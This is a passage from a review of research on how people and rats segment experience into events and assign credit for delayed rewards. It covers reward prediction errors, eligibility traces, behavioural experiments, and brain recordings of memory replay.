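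A reward prediction error is the reward received minus the reward expected. Rouhani and colleagues showed people photographs of scenes, each followed by a sum of money. In each block of 36 photographs, the sums stayed within 5 cents of an average for five to nine photographs, and then the average jumped up or down, producing reward prediction errors of 20 to 80 cents. People only watched, so their choices could not affect what they saw.

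Three of the experiments used recognition priming, in which people recognise a picture faster if the one that originally came before it has just reappeared. In the first two, with 27 and 83 participants, the preceding photograph still primed a photograph with a surprising reward, so the link between them had survived. The third, with 85 participants, tested the photographs on either side of the surprising one. Priming disappeared between these two, but remained between photographs the same distance apart in a steady stretch. The boundary apparently fell after the surprising photograph rather than before it.

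In the fourth experiment, people put pairs of photographs in order. When three photographs had come between the pair, people got 59 per cent right if the rewards had stayed steady and 51 per cent right if the rewards had jumped in between; chance was 50 per cent. A preregistered repeat with 77 people gave 59 and 52 per cent. The jump made no difference for pairs made up of the surprising photograph and the one just before it, although people were barely better than chance at ordering neighbouring photographs. Judgments of how far apart two photographs had been were inconsistent between the two samples.

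In this study, rises and falls in reward had similar effects on priming and order memory, and bigger surprises did not produce stronger boundaries. Both the sign and the size of a TD error matter, so the rewards seem to have acted more as evidence that something had changed than as a quantity to learn from.

Rouhani and colleagues simulated their results by making context drift faster at a surprising reward. This reproduced the priming results but wrongly predicted that people would order photographs better across a jump, because faster drift makes two contexts easier to tell apart. Pu and colleagues' model avoids this problem in their own data by moving context back toward the start.

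Rouhani and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the design. Every large surprise came with a lasting change in the rewards, so either the surprise or the change could have caused the boundary.

### Does a boundary need a surprise?

Güler, Serin and Günseli (2025), in *Prediction error is out of context*, separated prediction error from context change. People judged pictures of objects by a rule, such as whether the object was bigger than a shoebox. In some lists, one picture with a different category and rule interrupted the series, which then resumed. In others, the change lasted for about six pictures. Both changes violate an expectation, but only the second gives the person a new stable context. A final experiment used only lasting changes and showed a countdown to the next change in half of the lists.

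| Experiment (people) | What changed | Correct order, same event | Correct order, across a boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (40) | One odd item, then back | 68% | 64% |
| 2 (40) | A lasting change | 70% | 58% |
| 3 (53) | One odd item, then back | 64% | 57% |
| 3 (53) | A lasting change | 73% | 60% |
| 4 (70) | A lasting change, no countdown | 67% | 56% |
| 4 (70) | A lasting change, with countdown | 68% | 56% |

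Lasting changes produced the larger gaps. The countdown made no difference, and the data favoured equal gaps over unequal ones by about seven to one. Güler and colleagues conclude that stable contexts drive segmentation and that prediction error is not enough without them.

Their third experiment supports only part of that conclusion. A single odd item weakened order memory by 7 points, with strong statistical support, but there was only slight evidence that lasting changes weakened it more. The clear difference was that people judged pictures on either side of a lasting change to be further apart in time, while a single odd item had no such effect. Without a countdown, people may also have learned to expect a change every five to seven pictures, which would have made the "unpredictable" lists less surprising than intended.

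*Generating event boundaries in memory without prediction error*, a preprint by Shim, Mugisho and colleagues, reports a similar result but attributes it to a different cause. In the first experiment, 71 people had to say whether each picture was new or a repeat within the current segment. For half of the lists, a moving clock hand showed exactly when the next segment would start. Memory for order was better within segments than across them, with or without this warning.

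Shim and colleagues' second experiment kept the pictures and segments identical and changed only what people had to hold in mind. One group again looked for repeats within the segment, so they could clear the pictures from memory whenever a new segment began. The other group looked for pictures that had appeared exactly two places earlier, so the segments were irrelevant to their task. When two runs of the experiment were combined, the first group ordered pictures about 12 points better within segments than across them, while the second group showed no reliable difference. Shim and colleagues infer that people form a boundary when they drop information from working memory because it is no longer useful, whether or not the moment surprises them. However, the researchers excluded about half of the people in the first group, mostly for responding to repeats they had been told to ignore, so those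 who remained may have been unusually good at clearing their memory on cue.

Prediction uncertainty may also trigger event boundaries. When someone hangs up a dishcloth and could now do almost anything, a viewer who is unsure what comes next could start looking for clues to the next event before any prediction has failed. *Multiple event segmentation mechanisms in the human brain* compares two computer models that process the same films people watch. One starts a new event when its prediction error is too large. The other makes 32 predictions at each moment, switching off random parts of its network for each, and starts a new event when the predictions differ too much.

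Each model predicted human boundaries that the other missed, and uncertainty was the stronger predictor. Together they explained about 20 per cent of the variation in where people marked boundaries. The study estimated that any model could explain at most 36 per cent, because people disagree about where boundaries fall. It also linked the two signals to partly different patterns of brain activity. Nobody altered the films to raise error or uncertainty separately, so these results show which signals accompany boundaries in everyday activity but not what causes the boundaries.

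The experiments with warnings are good evidence that a boundary does not need a surprise. They show less clearly whether a surprise alone can create one, since a single odd item had a weak effect in one of Güler and colleagues' experiments and a clear effect in another. Outside the laboratory, the possible causes of a boundary usually occur together. For example, someone who leaves the kitchen for a meeting changes context, drops what she was keeping in mind and becomes less certain of what will happen next. Whether a boundary needs a surprise matters for agents that divide experience into events, because Chunked-TD puts no boundary at a transition that its model confidently predicts, whereas people often do.

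### A model that finds its own events

People may also infer what kind of situation they are in and feel a boundary when that inference changes. Franklin and colleagues implemented this idea in a program called Structured Event Memory. It treats each event, such as this morning's washing-up, as an instance of an event type, such as washing-up in general. Each type has its own small neural network, which has learned how scenes follow one another in events of that type. The program represents each scene as a list of numbers that describes the objects present and how they relate.

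At each moment the program works through four steps:

1. The network for every known type predicts the next scene.
2. The program compares each prediction with the scene that arrives. The smaller the error, the more probable the scene is under that type.
3. It multiplies that probability by a prior weight, which reflects how plausible the type was before the scene arrived, and chooses the type with the largest product.
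4. It trains the chosen type's network on the new scene and leaves the others alone.

The prior weights follow a simple rule:

weight of a known type = moments already assigned to it + a stickiness bonus if it is the current type

weight of a new type = a small constant

The bonus makes events last, since consecutive moments usually belong to the same event. The count favours familiar types, and the constant allows the program to discover new ones. Suppose the program has assigned 200 moments to washing-up and 50 to drying, with a bonus of 100 and a constant of 1. During washing-up, the weights are 300 for washing-up, 50 for drying and 1 for a new type. The actor then picks up a towel. This scene is 100 times more probable under drying than under washing-up, and 20 times more probable under a new type than under washing-up. Multiplying the weights by these ratios gives 300, 5,000 and 20,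 so drying has a probability of about 94 per cent and the program places a boundary. If the scene had been only three times more probable under drying, the program would have stayed with washing-up.

A boundary can also fall between two events of the same type. Franklin and colleagues trained the program on short exchanges in which one person asks a question and another answers. When the same question appeared twice in a row, the program inferred that the event had started again, even though the two scenes were identical. It also applied the pattern to people who were not in its training data, giving an 82 per cent probability that a new person's answer belonged to the same event as the question.

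Keeping event types separate protects what the program has learned. Franklin and colleagues showed it a question-and-answer exchange after a different event about a dog and a cat. Its error in predicting the answer was 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. A version forced to treat everything as one event had an error of 0.97, because learning about the animals had overwritten what it knew about conversations. Franklin and colleagues say grouping scenes by event type makes credit assignment efficient, but credit assignment here means deciding which network should learn from a scene. The program has no rewards or values.

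To compare the program with people, the researchers ran it on the three films without telling it what a person or a sink was. A separate network first compressed each frame from more than 230,000 numbers to 100. In the dishwashing film, 44 per cent of the program's runs placed a boundary as the actor approached the sink, almost exactly the same share as among viewers. No run placed one when the actor turned on the water, a small change on the screen that viewers noticed because they knew what it meant. Over all three films, the program's boundaries correlated with the group's at 0.17, below the human average of 0.29 but within the range of individual viewers. This match was modest, but far better than that of randomly shuffled boundaries.

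The program decides on each boundary as it goes and never revises it. That would be a handicap for the cook with the flat cake, who may see only afterwards that the phone call split her measuring into two events. When the program recalls an event, it fills gaps in a noisy record with what usually happens in events of that type. People who have read several stories about visits to doctors and dentists often remember a character waiting when the story never mentioned it, and the program makes the same mistake. A person who assigns blame from memory could therefore blame a step she normally takes but skipped this time.

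### Packaging the past and weakening its links

These effects could help or hinder someone trying to credit an earlier action. Suppose a person playing the key-and-door task perceives a boundary on leaving the key room. If people remember boundary moments as well as these experiments suggest, she should easily recall the key at the door. She would also recall its surroundings, as part of a single event that she could credit directly from the door.

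Event boundaries look harmful for passing value back from event to event, because a person has to know which event came before which, and boundaries weaken that knowledge. Order also matters for assigning blame, since a cause must come before its effect. People who sorted photographs across a jump in reward did barely better than chance, and someone with such poor memory for order could credit an outcome to an action she took after it. Everyday events are easier to order than unrelated photographs, because a person can work out that she must have picked up the key before she opened the door.

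The outcome itself may add a boundary. In *Building and breaking the chain*, Rouhani, Clewett and Antony propose that cues which reliably predict reward slow the drift of context and so bind a stretch of experience, while surprising outcomes that signal a changed situation speed up the drift and split the stretch. They built the proposal into a simulation of order memory. If it is right, a player who confidently expects the prize would link the events on the way to the door more closely. An unexpected prize would stay tied to the moment just before it, as the surprising photographs did. That moment is the walk to the door, and the key came several boundaries earlier.

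None of these experiments measured credit assignment. Participants judged the order of pictures, recognised them or marked event boundaries in films, but never had to change a choice because of what a remembered event had led to. Experiments in which an outcome arrives well after the choice that caused it could show whether grouping experience into events helps credit assignment more than the weaker links between events hurt it.

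## Behavioural experiments on how people credit earlier choices

Experimenters can find out which earlier choices people credit for a reward by delaying the reward and watching what they choose next. If people then make a choice more often, they have given it some of the credit, whether or not it led to the reward. Most researchers who have done this wanted to tell learning rules apart and did not consider event boundaries.

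### One reward can reach several earlier choices

In *One-shot learning and behavioral eligibility traces in sequential decision making*, Lehmann, Xu and colleagues (2019) built a task in which one-step TD learning and an eligibility trace predict different choices after a single reward.

People moved through a set of six pictures by pressing one of two buttons at each, until they reached a goal. The experimenters rigged the first run so that any three presses led to the goal, passing through a picture two steps from it and then a picture one step from it. The buttons each person had pressed then became the correct ones. In the second run, half of the people started from a new picture that led straight to the picture two steps from the goal. One-step learning predicts that they would press the two buttons equally often at the picture two steps from the goal, because only the last choice before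 the goal has gained any value. A trace predicts that they would repeat the button they had pressed at that picture in the first run.

After a reward, the 12 people who saw pictures repeated their earlier press 85 per cent of the time. Groups of 15 and 22 people, who had sounds or screen positions instead of pictures, also repeated it more often than chance. In a control experiment, ten people came back to a picture without receiving a reward in between, and they repeated their earlier press only 56 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. The reward therefore explains most of the effect, rather than a habit of repeating.

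Lehmann and colleagues fitted a trace to all the choices and found that it fades with a time constant of about 10 seconds. An action 10 seconds before a reward would get about 37 per cent as much credit as one just before the reward. If the same time constant held in the original key-and-door task, where collecting apples takes 30 seconds, picking up the key would get about 5 per cent.

The estimate comes from decisions a few seconds apart, and the researchers did not systematically vary the gaps, so they could not tell whether the trace fades with time or with each new state or action. A trace that fades with time would be unaffected by event boundaries, while one that fades as the situation changes might drop sharply at them. The choices could also come from a different mechanism. Someone who remembered the whole first run and went back over it after reaching the goal would press the same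 button, and Lehmann and colleagues count such methods as part of the trace family.

In *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior*, Kahn, Bassett and Daw (2025) looked for traces in people's predictions. A successor representation is a table of how often each state is likely to be followed by every other state, with later visits counting less. Multiplying a state's counts by the reward in each following state and adding the results gives that state's value, so learning the table poses much the same problem as passing back credit.

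Kahn and colleagues used data from an earlier experiment in which people responded to 1,500 cues in a row by pressing the matching keys as fast as they could. The cues followed a random walk through one of three kinds of network, and the analysis covered 173, 185 and 177 people. Because people respond faster to a cue they expect, the researchers could use reaction times to estimate λ, which sets how long a trace lasts. They got 0.75, 0.64 and 0.79 for the three networks. Earlier work had usually assumed that λ was zero.

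A second test compared response times without fitting a model. Suppose someone sees cue S, then another cue, then T, and then S again. If she learns with a trace, she has already linked S to T and should respond faster if T comes next. People were about 30 milliseconds faster than in matched sequences where S had not come before the first T. A similar test for bootstrapping found a difference of only 3.5 milliseconds, but it had about a sixth as many observations and could have missed an effect as large as the one for traces.

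Even with the highest estimates of both λ and the discount factor, less than 3 per cent of a trace would remain after ten steps. People also tended to expect whatever had appeared recently, no matter what came before it, and this simpler habit influenced their reaction times more than the successor representation did. Participants earned no rewards and made no choices, so the study shows only how people learn to predict over a delay, which is one part of assigning credit.

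### Aiming credit past unrelated choices

At the door, an eligibility trace would credit the last few apples far more than the earlier key. A person who knows which earlier choice led to a reward could credit only that choice. In *Information uncertainty influences learning strategy from sequentially delayed rewards*, Maulhardt, Solway and Charpentier (2026) tested which of these two strategies 142 people used.

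In each of two sessions, participants made 336 choices between pairs drawn from eight symbols. Four symbols gave points immediately and four gave them two trials later, and the amounts drifted over time. If a symbol chosen two trials earlier gave 4 points and the current one gave 1, participants saw the two amounts separately in one session and only the total of 5 in the other.

The researchers compared three learning models. The first is an eligibility trace driven by a single prediction error. The second, which they call tabular, updates the current choice and the choice two trials back, but not the one in between. The third is a hybrid of the two. The fit scores below penalise extra parameters, and lower scores are better.

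| Feedback and session | Better symbol chosen | Trace | Tabular | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, first session (74 people) | 71% | 360 | 358 | 343 |
| Total only, second session (same people) | 65% | 361 | 383 | 358 |
| Total only, first session (68 people) | 61% | 392 | 411 | 391 |
| Separate, second session (same people) | 64% | 391 | 400 | 384 |

Separate amounts increased the weight of the tabular strategy in people's choices by about a third of a standard deviation. The weight of the trace stayed the same, so people seem to have added aimed credit without giving up the trace. People who started with separate amounts also used both strategies more in both sessions. But the tabular model fit better than the trace only in the first row, and only slightly.

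People also gave some credit to the wrong choice. Maulhardt and colleagues looked at cases where someone had chosen a symbol with a delayed outcome and could choose it again three trials later. With separate amounts, people were 21 to 30 percentage points more likely to choose the symbol again if it had brought a gain rather than a loss. The feedback shown immediately after the choice belonged to an earlier symbol, but a gain there still raised the chance by 4 to 13 points.

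Separate feedback made the task easier as well as more informative, and the design could not fully distinguish the two effects. The delay was also always two trials, so people could assign credit by counting back, without searching their memory for the right event. *A State-Transition-Free Delayed-Feedback Task Elicits Heterogeneous Human Responses* (Hirata, Sato and colleagues, 2025) used a less direct design, in which a choice between two symbols gave no reward at the time but determined the reward on a later trial, regardless of the symbols then on screen. As the title indicates, people differed in how they responded to the task.

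### Crediting a cause that nobody saw

People who know how a task works can credit a cause they did not observe. Moran, Dayan and Dolan (2021), in *Efficiency and prioritization of inference-based credit assignment*, first taught 40 participants the favourite animal and favourite vegetable of each of four pictured people. Two of the four people shared each favourite. On each of 360 trials, participants chose between two of the people and then saw the chosen person's two favourites in turn, each with a £1 coin or nothing.

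Suppose a participant chooses a woman who likes monkeys and garlic, and the monkey brings a coin. A bearded man the participant did not choose also likes monkeys, so he is now a better choice too. Participants chose such people more often after a coin, with very strong statistical support, so they had credited the monkey as well as the woman.

On a third of trials, a curtain hid the first favourite. A participant who saw a coin beside the curtain and then the garlic could infer that the hidden favourite was the monkey. The hidden favourite got about as much credit as it did when visible. The garlic, which was visible, got less than usual, possibly because the inference drew effort away from it. This reduction is much less certain than the finding that people credited causes they had to infer, as the study had 40 participants and the key comparisons had p-values of 0.045 and 0.047.

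Inference can also move credit away from what a person did. Doody, Van Swieten and Manohar (2022), in *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values*, analysed data from 26 people who chose between two coloured shapes. The chosen colour led to one of two second choices 70 per cent of the time and to the other 30 per cent. The shape had no effect, and the researchers told participants so, but still asked them to rate how rewarding each shape was.

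People rated a shape higher if it had led to a reward, especially when the reward had come by the usual route rather than the rare one. The best explanation was that people credited a reward to the choice that would normally have led to it. People who had not been told the structure of the task showed no such effect. Doody and colleagues compare this to carrying an umbrella on a summer's day when it happens to pour. Someone who knows that rain is more common in winter might conclude that she should carry an umbrella in winter.

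The cook with the flat cake could likewise blame the missing baking powder without remembering the phone call, if she knows what baking powder does. Correctly identifying a cause is therefore weak evidence that someone retrieved a memory of the event, unless the link between cause and outcome is too arbitrary to guess.

### Rewards strengthen memory for what came before

When people can't infer what caused an outcome, they have to rely on memory. Braun, Wimmer and Shohamy (2018), in *Retroactive and graded prioritization of memory by reward*, found that a reward can strengthen memories of what preceded it. People explored 22 mazes, each a grid of 25 squares, and saw a picture of a different object at each step. Half of the mazes ended with a gold coin worth $1. People didn't know beforehand how a maze would end, so any difference in memory between rewarded and unrewarded mazes had to arise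 after they had seen the objects.

In a surprise test 24 hours later, 23 people were more likely to recognise objects that had appeared closer to the coin at the end of a maze. The slope relating memory to distance from the end was −0.16 (in log-odds) for mazes with a coin and −0.05, indistinguishable from zero, for mazes without one. Another 21 people tested after 15 minutes showed no such pattern, but five further groups of 21 to 32 people tested after 24 hours did.

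The effect was also stronger when people rested longer after a maze, within a range of 15 to 25 seconds. It persisted in three groups that did another task during the rest, so deliberate rehearsal does not explain it. Braun and colleagues suspect that the brain replays the path after a reward.

This kind of strengthening could make credit assignment easier on another day, but it would not favour the right memory, because it depends on closeness to the reward and the key is furthest from the reward in the key-and-door task. It also comes too late to help someone who is standing at the door. None of the tests measured value, since people identified old objects and put them back in their squares but never chose between them.

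Chamberlain, Shohamy and Baldassano (2026), in *Prioritizing Detailed Item Memories Through Post-Encoding Motivation Requires Consolidation*, came closer to testing whether value attaches to whole events. In two online experiments, with 420 and 483 people, pictures came in groups of four. The border colour changed with every group and the question people answered about each picture changed regularly, which produced the usual boundary effect on order memory. Between groups, an arrow showed whether correct answers about one group's pictures would earn 8 cents each in a later test. The arrow referred to the next group for some people and to the group that had just ended for others, who therefore learned what an event was worth only at its boundary.

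In both experiments, an arrow after the event improved memory for the pictures only when the test came 24 hours later, and the gain was small, roughly 1.5 percentage points. An arrow before the event helped both after three minutes and after a day. The results for border colours were less consistent, because an arrow after the event helped immediately in the second experiment.

Memory for pictures in neighbouring events did not improve, so the effect of the arrow stopped at the boundary. But the instructions had told people which four pictures each arrow referred to, and people did not have to work out what had caused anything. The study shows that people can selectively strengthen an event after it ends if they already know which event matters.

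### Does credit cross an event boundary?

No published experiment appears to have placed an event boundary between a choice and its reward and measured whether people still credited the choice. Some related studies give reason to expect that a boundary would weaken credit, while others suggest that it could help.

*Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior* (2026) links credit to event files, which are brief memories that bind together what a person saw, what they did and what followed. Because an event file can include details such as the position of a button, people may credit the position even when it has no effect on the reward. *Knock, knock* (2026) found that walking through a doorway weakened these bindings but did not eliminate them. If credit depends on event files, walking through a doorway between a choice and its reward should also reduce the credit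 but not eliminate it. The doorway study did not test this because it involved no rewards.

A boundary might also keep credit from spreading too widely. In *Event segmentation aligns emotional learning and episodic memory*, a 2026 preprint, people learned which pictures went with electric shocks, and explicit boundaries between the phases of learning made their memory a day later more selective. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, a 2026 review, describes evidence that people judge causes better after a delay if cues show how the trials are structured. A boundary could be such a cue if it showed which choices belonged with which outcome.

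A decisive experiment would move the boundary and keep everything else fixed. In each run, people would choose between two unfamiliar symbols at each of 12 steps, 2.5 seconds apart. Only the choice at step 4 would affect the chance of a coin at step 10, 15 seconds later. The background colour and the question people answer would change together after step 2 in every run. They would change again either after step 7, which puts a boundary between the choice and the coin, or after step 11, after the coin. Both kinds of run would have the same delay and number of boundaries, and the important choice would come at the same point in its event.

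When the symbols from step 4 return in a later run, the experimenter would compare how often people repeat their choice after a coin and after no coin. The symbols from the other steps would return too, to show whether irrelevant choices had gained credit. The main accounts make different predictions:

| How credit travels | Credit for the choice at step 4 when a boundary intervenes | Credit for irrelevant choices |
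|---|---|---|
| Trace that fades with time | Same as without the boundary | Largest for the latest choices |
| Trace that also drops at boundaries | Smaller | Larger for choices after the boundary |
| Chain from event to event | None after the first coin, then growing over repeated runs | Shared by all choices in a credited event |
| Jump to a remembered choice | Same, if the person recalls the choice | Little or none |

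The coin could itself create an event boundary, since Rouhani and colleagues found that a surprising reward can do so. Keeping the coin's size and timing constant would limit the surprise, and any boundary it still created would occur in both kinds of run.

If the boundary did reduce credit, the experimenter could repeat the study and show the background colour from step 4 again just as the coin appears. This reminder should not help if the memory trace has faded, but a participant who had failed to recall the earlier event might now recall it and credit the choice she made there.

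## Brain recordings of past events being reactivated at boundaries and after reward

If people assign credit to a distant choice by remembering it, some of the brain activity from the earlier event should reappear when the outcome arrives. Researchers have recorded past events being reactivated at boundaries between events and shortly after rewards. Most experiments have studied these separately, using either scene changes without rewards or rewards without scene changes.

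### Earlier scenes reappear when a scene ends

Hahamy, Dubossarsky and Behrens (2023), in *The human brain reactivates context-specific past information at event boundaries*, reanalysed two functional MRI datasets. Functional MRI tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity by several seconds. In the first dataset, 17 people watched the first 48 minutes of an episode of the television series *Sherlock*. In the second, 25 people listened to a 56-minute story in which two unrelated storylines alternated for 30 scenes and then merged for the last 15. Earlier researchers, rather than the participants, had marked the episode's event boundaries at major shifts in the plot, and the story was already divided into scenes of about a minute.

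For each small sphere of brain tissue, Hahamy and colleagues took the pattern of activity at the moment a scene ended and compared it with the average pattern during every other scene, leaving out the one that had just finished. A resemblance between the end of scene 8 and scene 4 could mean that scene 4 had come back to mind. It could also mean that both scenes had the same characters in the same room. But in that case the end of scene 4 should resemble scene 8 just as much, and nobody can remember a scene she has not yet seen. So the researchers subtracted one direction from the other:

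reactivation index = average similarity to earlier scenes − average similarity to later scenes

If scene endings correlate at 0.08 with earlier scenes and at 0.05 with later ones, the index is the difference, 0.03. The subtraction cancels out whatever the scenes have in common.

In both sets of scans, the index was above zero in three places: the rear part of the hippocampus; the precuneus and neighbouring retrosplenial cortex, on the inner surface at the back of the brain; and the angular gyrus and neighbouring lateral occipital cortex, on the outer surface. It peaked six to nine seconds after a boundary, as expected from the lag in blood flow, and was higher at boundaries than 7.5 or 15 seconds to either side. The researchers then located the regions in one set of scans and measured the effect in the other. The effect was clearly significant in the two cortical regions. In the hippocampus,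 it was significant when they compared patterns between people, but within single brains the combined p-value of 0.038 missed the threshold of 0.017 that they had set for testing three regions.

Hahamy and colleagues also tested whether relevant scenes were reactivated more strongly than irrelevant ones. They counted the words in each scene and treated scenes with similar vocabulary as related. Related scenes were reactivated more strongly in the precuneus and retrosplenial cortex for both the film and the story, but in the hippocampus and angular gyrus only for the film.

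Shared vocabulary is only a rough measure of whether two scenes are relevant to each other, and a poor measure of whether one caused the other. A scene about a phone call and a scene about a flat cake might share no words, even if one explains the other. The index also averages over all earlier scenes, so it can't identify which event was reactivated at a given boundary or whether several were reactivated in order. Participants made no choices and earned no rewards in the scanner, so the study shows only that the brain recalls distant events at boundaries, not that it changes their value.

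The ventral tegmental area, which could help with that second step, also responds at boundaries. This small cluster of cells in the midbrain releases dopamine, a chemical messenger that many researchers think carries something like the TD error. In *Dopaminergic processes predict temporal distortions in event memory*, Morrow, Huang and Clewett (2026) scanned 32 people as they looked at lists of objects. Before each object a tone played in one ear, and after every eight objects the tone changed pitch and moved to the other ear. The ventral tegmental area responded more strongly to these switches than to repeated tones. The stronger its response to a switch, the further apart in time people later judged the objects on either side, although the true gap was always about 32.5 seconds.

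For objects within one event, the response to the tones did not predict judgments of distance, but the difference between the two kinds of pair was not significant when tested directly (p = 0.16). A switch also told people to answer with the other hand, so the region may respond to any signal that calls for a change in behaviour. Functional MRI also does not measure dopamine directly. If dopamine rises at boundaries, it would do so at about the time earlier scenes are reactivated, which is when a brain would need it to revalue old events.

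### Reverse replay after reward in rats

Functional MRI is too slow to show the order in which memories return, but electrodes in a rat's hippocampus are fast enough. The hippocampus contains place cells, each of which fires mainly when the rat is in a particular spot. When the rat pauses or sleeps, these cells sometimes fire again in a sequence that traces a path. This replay happens within a ripple, a burst of network activity lasting 50 to 100 milliseconds (Pfeiffer, 2018, *The content of hippocampal “replay”*). Replay can run forward, in the order the rat travelled, or in reverse. Reverse replay can appear after a single run along a new track, and rats can replay a place after leaving it.

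Foster and Wilson first reported reverse replay in 2006, in rats eating at the end of a track. *Correlates of reward-predictive value in learning-related hippocampal neural activity* describes the function they proposed for it. In their account, food triggers a dopamine signal that starts quickly and fades slowly. During a reverse replay, the cells for the places nearest the food fire first, while dopamine is high, and the cells for the start of the track fire last. If each place gains value in proportion to the dopamine present when its cells fire, values will rise toward the food, and the rat can follow that gradient next time. The replay acts as an eligibility trace, but it compresses a run of several seconds into a fraction of a second, so the trace of the run's start has much less time to fade.

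Ambrose and colleagues (2016) changed the amount of food at one end of a track and found that reverse replay became more frequent with a larger reward and less frequent with a smaller one, while forward replay did not change. In *Spatial localization of hippocampal replay requires dopamine signaling*, Kleinman and Foster (2025) tested whether this effect depends on dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area. They gave four rats a modified gene that let a drug suppress those neurons, and gave three control rats a version without that effect. Each rat ran back and forth for 0.1 ml of chocolate at each end. After 10 to 20 laps, the reward at one end rose to 0.4 ml without warning, and later it fell back.

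The table gives the rate of reverse replay, in rats with the modified gene, at the end where the reward grew.

| Track | Injection | Reverse replays per 1,000 seconds, equal rewards | Reverse replays per 1,000 seconds, unequal rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Salt water | 3.3 | 12.8 |
| Familiar | Drug | 3.3 | 13.9 |
| New | Salt water | 1.9 | 12.1 |
| New | Drug | 5.3 | 11.6 |

When the neurons were suppressed on a new track, replay still increased at the end with the larger reward. But it also rose at the other end, from 17.3 to 24.9 per 1,000 seconds, so the larger reward no longer drew a larger share of replay. On familiar tracks, the drug made no difference. Kleinman and Foster suggest that the locus coeruleus, a brainstem region that also releases dopamine, can supply it instead once a place is familiar.

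The evidence comes from few animals and few events. Even with normal dopamine, the rats produced only about one detectable reverse replay in every eight visits to the richer end. Kleinman and Foster did not measure how much the drug suppressed the neurons, and they expect the suppression was only partial. Under the drug, the rats still behaved as if they knew which end was better, cutting short their visits to the poorer end as they did without it. On a task this simple, an animal can apparently learn that one place has become relatively worse without biasing its replay toward the better one.

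In a second experiment, the reward at one end varied at random between nothing and 0.8 ml. Ripples were more frequent after larger rewards, and slightly less frequent if the previous reward at that end had been large. A reward prediction error should show the same pattern, because a given reward is more surprising after a small one. The drug did not alter this pattern, but the correlations with the previous reward were weak (about −0.1), and the experiment included only two rats with the modified gene.

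Researchers dispute whether dopamine signals a TD error at all. TD learning works forward, from a cue to the reward it predicts. Jeong and colleagues proposed in 2022 that animals instead look backward for causes when a reward arrives. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* (2025) sets out their model, which compares the strength of a cue's trace when a reward arrives with its usual strength at other times. The model then uses how often the cue precedes a reward to work out how often a reward follows the cue. If a tone came before 90 per cent of rewards, and rewards are a third as common as tones, a reward follows 30 per cent of tones. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026) supports the model by showing that the amount animals learn from each reward grows in proportion to the time between rewards. Qian and colleagues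 argued for forward prediction because extra rewards that came without warning weakened a learned link more than extra rewards that followed a different cue. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) answers that animals may treat two cues for the same reward as partly interchangeable, which would protect the link. Even if the backward account is right, animals would be searching a fading trace and not a stored record of an event, so a cue as remote as the key would still be hard to link to the reward.

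### Replay in people, and routes they did not take

Magnetoencephalography (MEG) records the magnetic fields that neural activity produces, fast enough for researchers to look for replay in people. In *Human Replay Spontaneously Reorganizes Experience*, Liu, Dolan and colleagues (2019) first taught 21 people a rule for unscrambling sequences of pictures. The next day, the participants saw eight new pictures in a scrambled order and could use the rule to work out two true sequences, A–B–C–D and A′–B′–C′–D′. Liu and colleagues then used a classifier, trained beforehand on each person's brain response to each picture, to search recordings from five minutes of rest for signs that one picture followed another at a regular interval.

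Brain recordings showed the pictures being reactivated in their true order, about 40 milliseconds apart, rather than the order in which people had seen them. People then learned that the last picture of one sequence brought money. In the next rest period, that sequence ran in reverse, from the reward back to the first picture, while the other sequence still tended to run forward. The reversal already appeared just after people saw the coin.

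A replay that runs backward from the reward follows the same order as a backward sweep, so it could pass value along the sequence. But the participants already knew which pictures belonged to the rewarded sequence, and answered questions about it with 98.6 per cent accuracy. The experiment provides no evidence that they learned anything from the reversed replay.

*Experience replay supports non-local learning* (Liu, Mattar and colleagues, 2020) linked backward replay to choice. People learned six routes, one from each of three starting pictures to each of two end pictures. Then, starting from one of the three pictures, they learned that only one of the two ends gave a reward. Someone who understands the layout should now also prefer the routes to that end from the other two starting pictures, even though she has not just taken them. A simple eligibility trace would update only the route she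 took.

After a reward, the researchers found backward replay of the routes people had not taken, with 160 milliseconds between one picture and the next. This replay was associated with better learning of the values of those choices, and both were stronger where learning would bring more benefit later. Of the results in this section, this is the closest to showing a brain passing value back through remembered experience. But it is a correlation, and someone who grasps the layout well may both replay more and choose better. An earlier functional MRI study, *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* (2018), similarly found that the more people replayed during rest, the more they changed their choices after rewards had changed.

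These findings depend on detecting replay, which is difficult. *Challenges in replay detection by TDLM in post-encoding resting state* (2026) describes problems in detecting replay at rest with the statistical method used in much of the human MEG work. Backward replay also occurs without reward. In *Replay in the human visual cortex during brief task pauses* (2025), people who were learning the order of a series of pictures without being asked to replayed the pictures backward during ten-second pauses. Backward replay alone is therefore weak evidence of credit assignment.

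### Does learning need replay?

Preventing replay is one way to test whether it causes learning. In *Prioritized experience replays on a hippocampal predictive map for learning*, Igata, Ikegaya and Sasaki (2020) trained rats to run from a start area to a checkpoint for a small drink, then to a goal for a drink ten times as large. When the researchers moved the checkpoint, the rats at first kept to the old route, then visited the new checkpoint after reaching the goal, and after an average of 26 trials settled on the short route through the new checkpoint.

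In five rats, the researchers decoded which stretch of path each burst of hippocampal activity represented. Late in learning, but before the rats had settled on the short route, the stretch from the start to the new checkpoint became the most common, even though the rats had run it only a few times. On average, it began to appear more often about 16 trials before the rats settled on the short route, though the timing varied widely. Stretches leading to the small new drink also appeared more often than the stretch leading to the large familiar one, so reward size did not determine what the rats replayed.

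In another group of rats, a brief electrical pulse cut off each ripple as it began. These rats first found the short route as soon as the others did, and took as many trials to learn it. But after finding it they kept switching between routes, while control rats that received the pulse a quarter of a second later did not. Replay therefore seems to help rats stick to a good route more than it helps them find one. The pulses disrupted all ripples, whichever path they represented, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the unstable behaviour came from a failure to credit one part of the route.

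### Holding a choice in mind until its outcome arrives

Witkowski, Rondot and colleagues (2025), in *Neural mechanisms of credit assignment for delayed outcomes during contingent learning*, looked for brain activity representing a choice at the moment its outcome appeared. Twenty people in an MRI scanner chose repeatedly between two abstract shapes, each of which led to one of two gift cards with a probability that drifted over time. In the direct condition, the gift card appeared four to eight seconds after the choice. In the indirect condition, people made another choice before seeing the gift card, so the outcome on the screen always belonged to the previous trial. The experimenters told people which condition they were in, and people credited the right choice in both, though somewhat less precisely in the indirect one.

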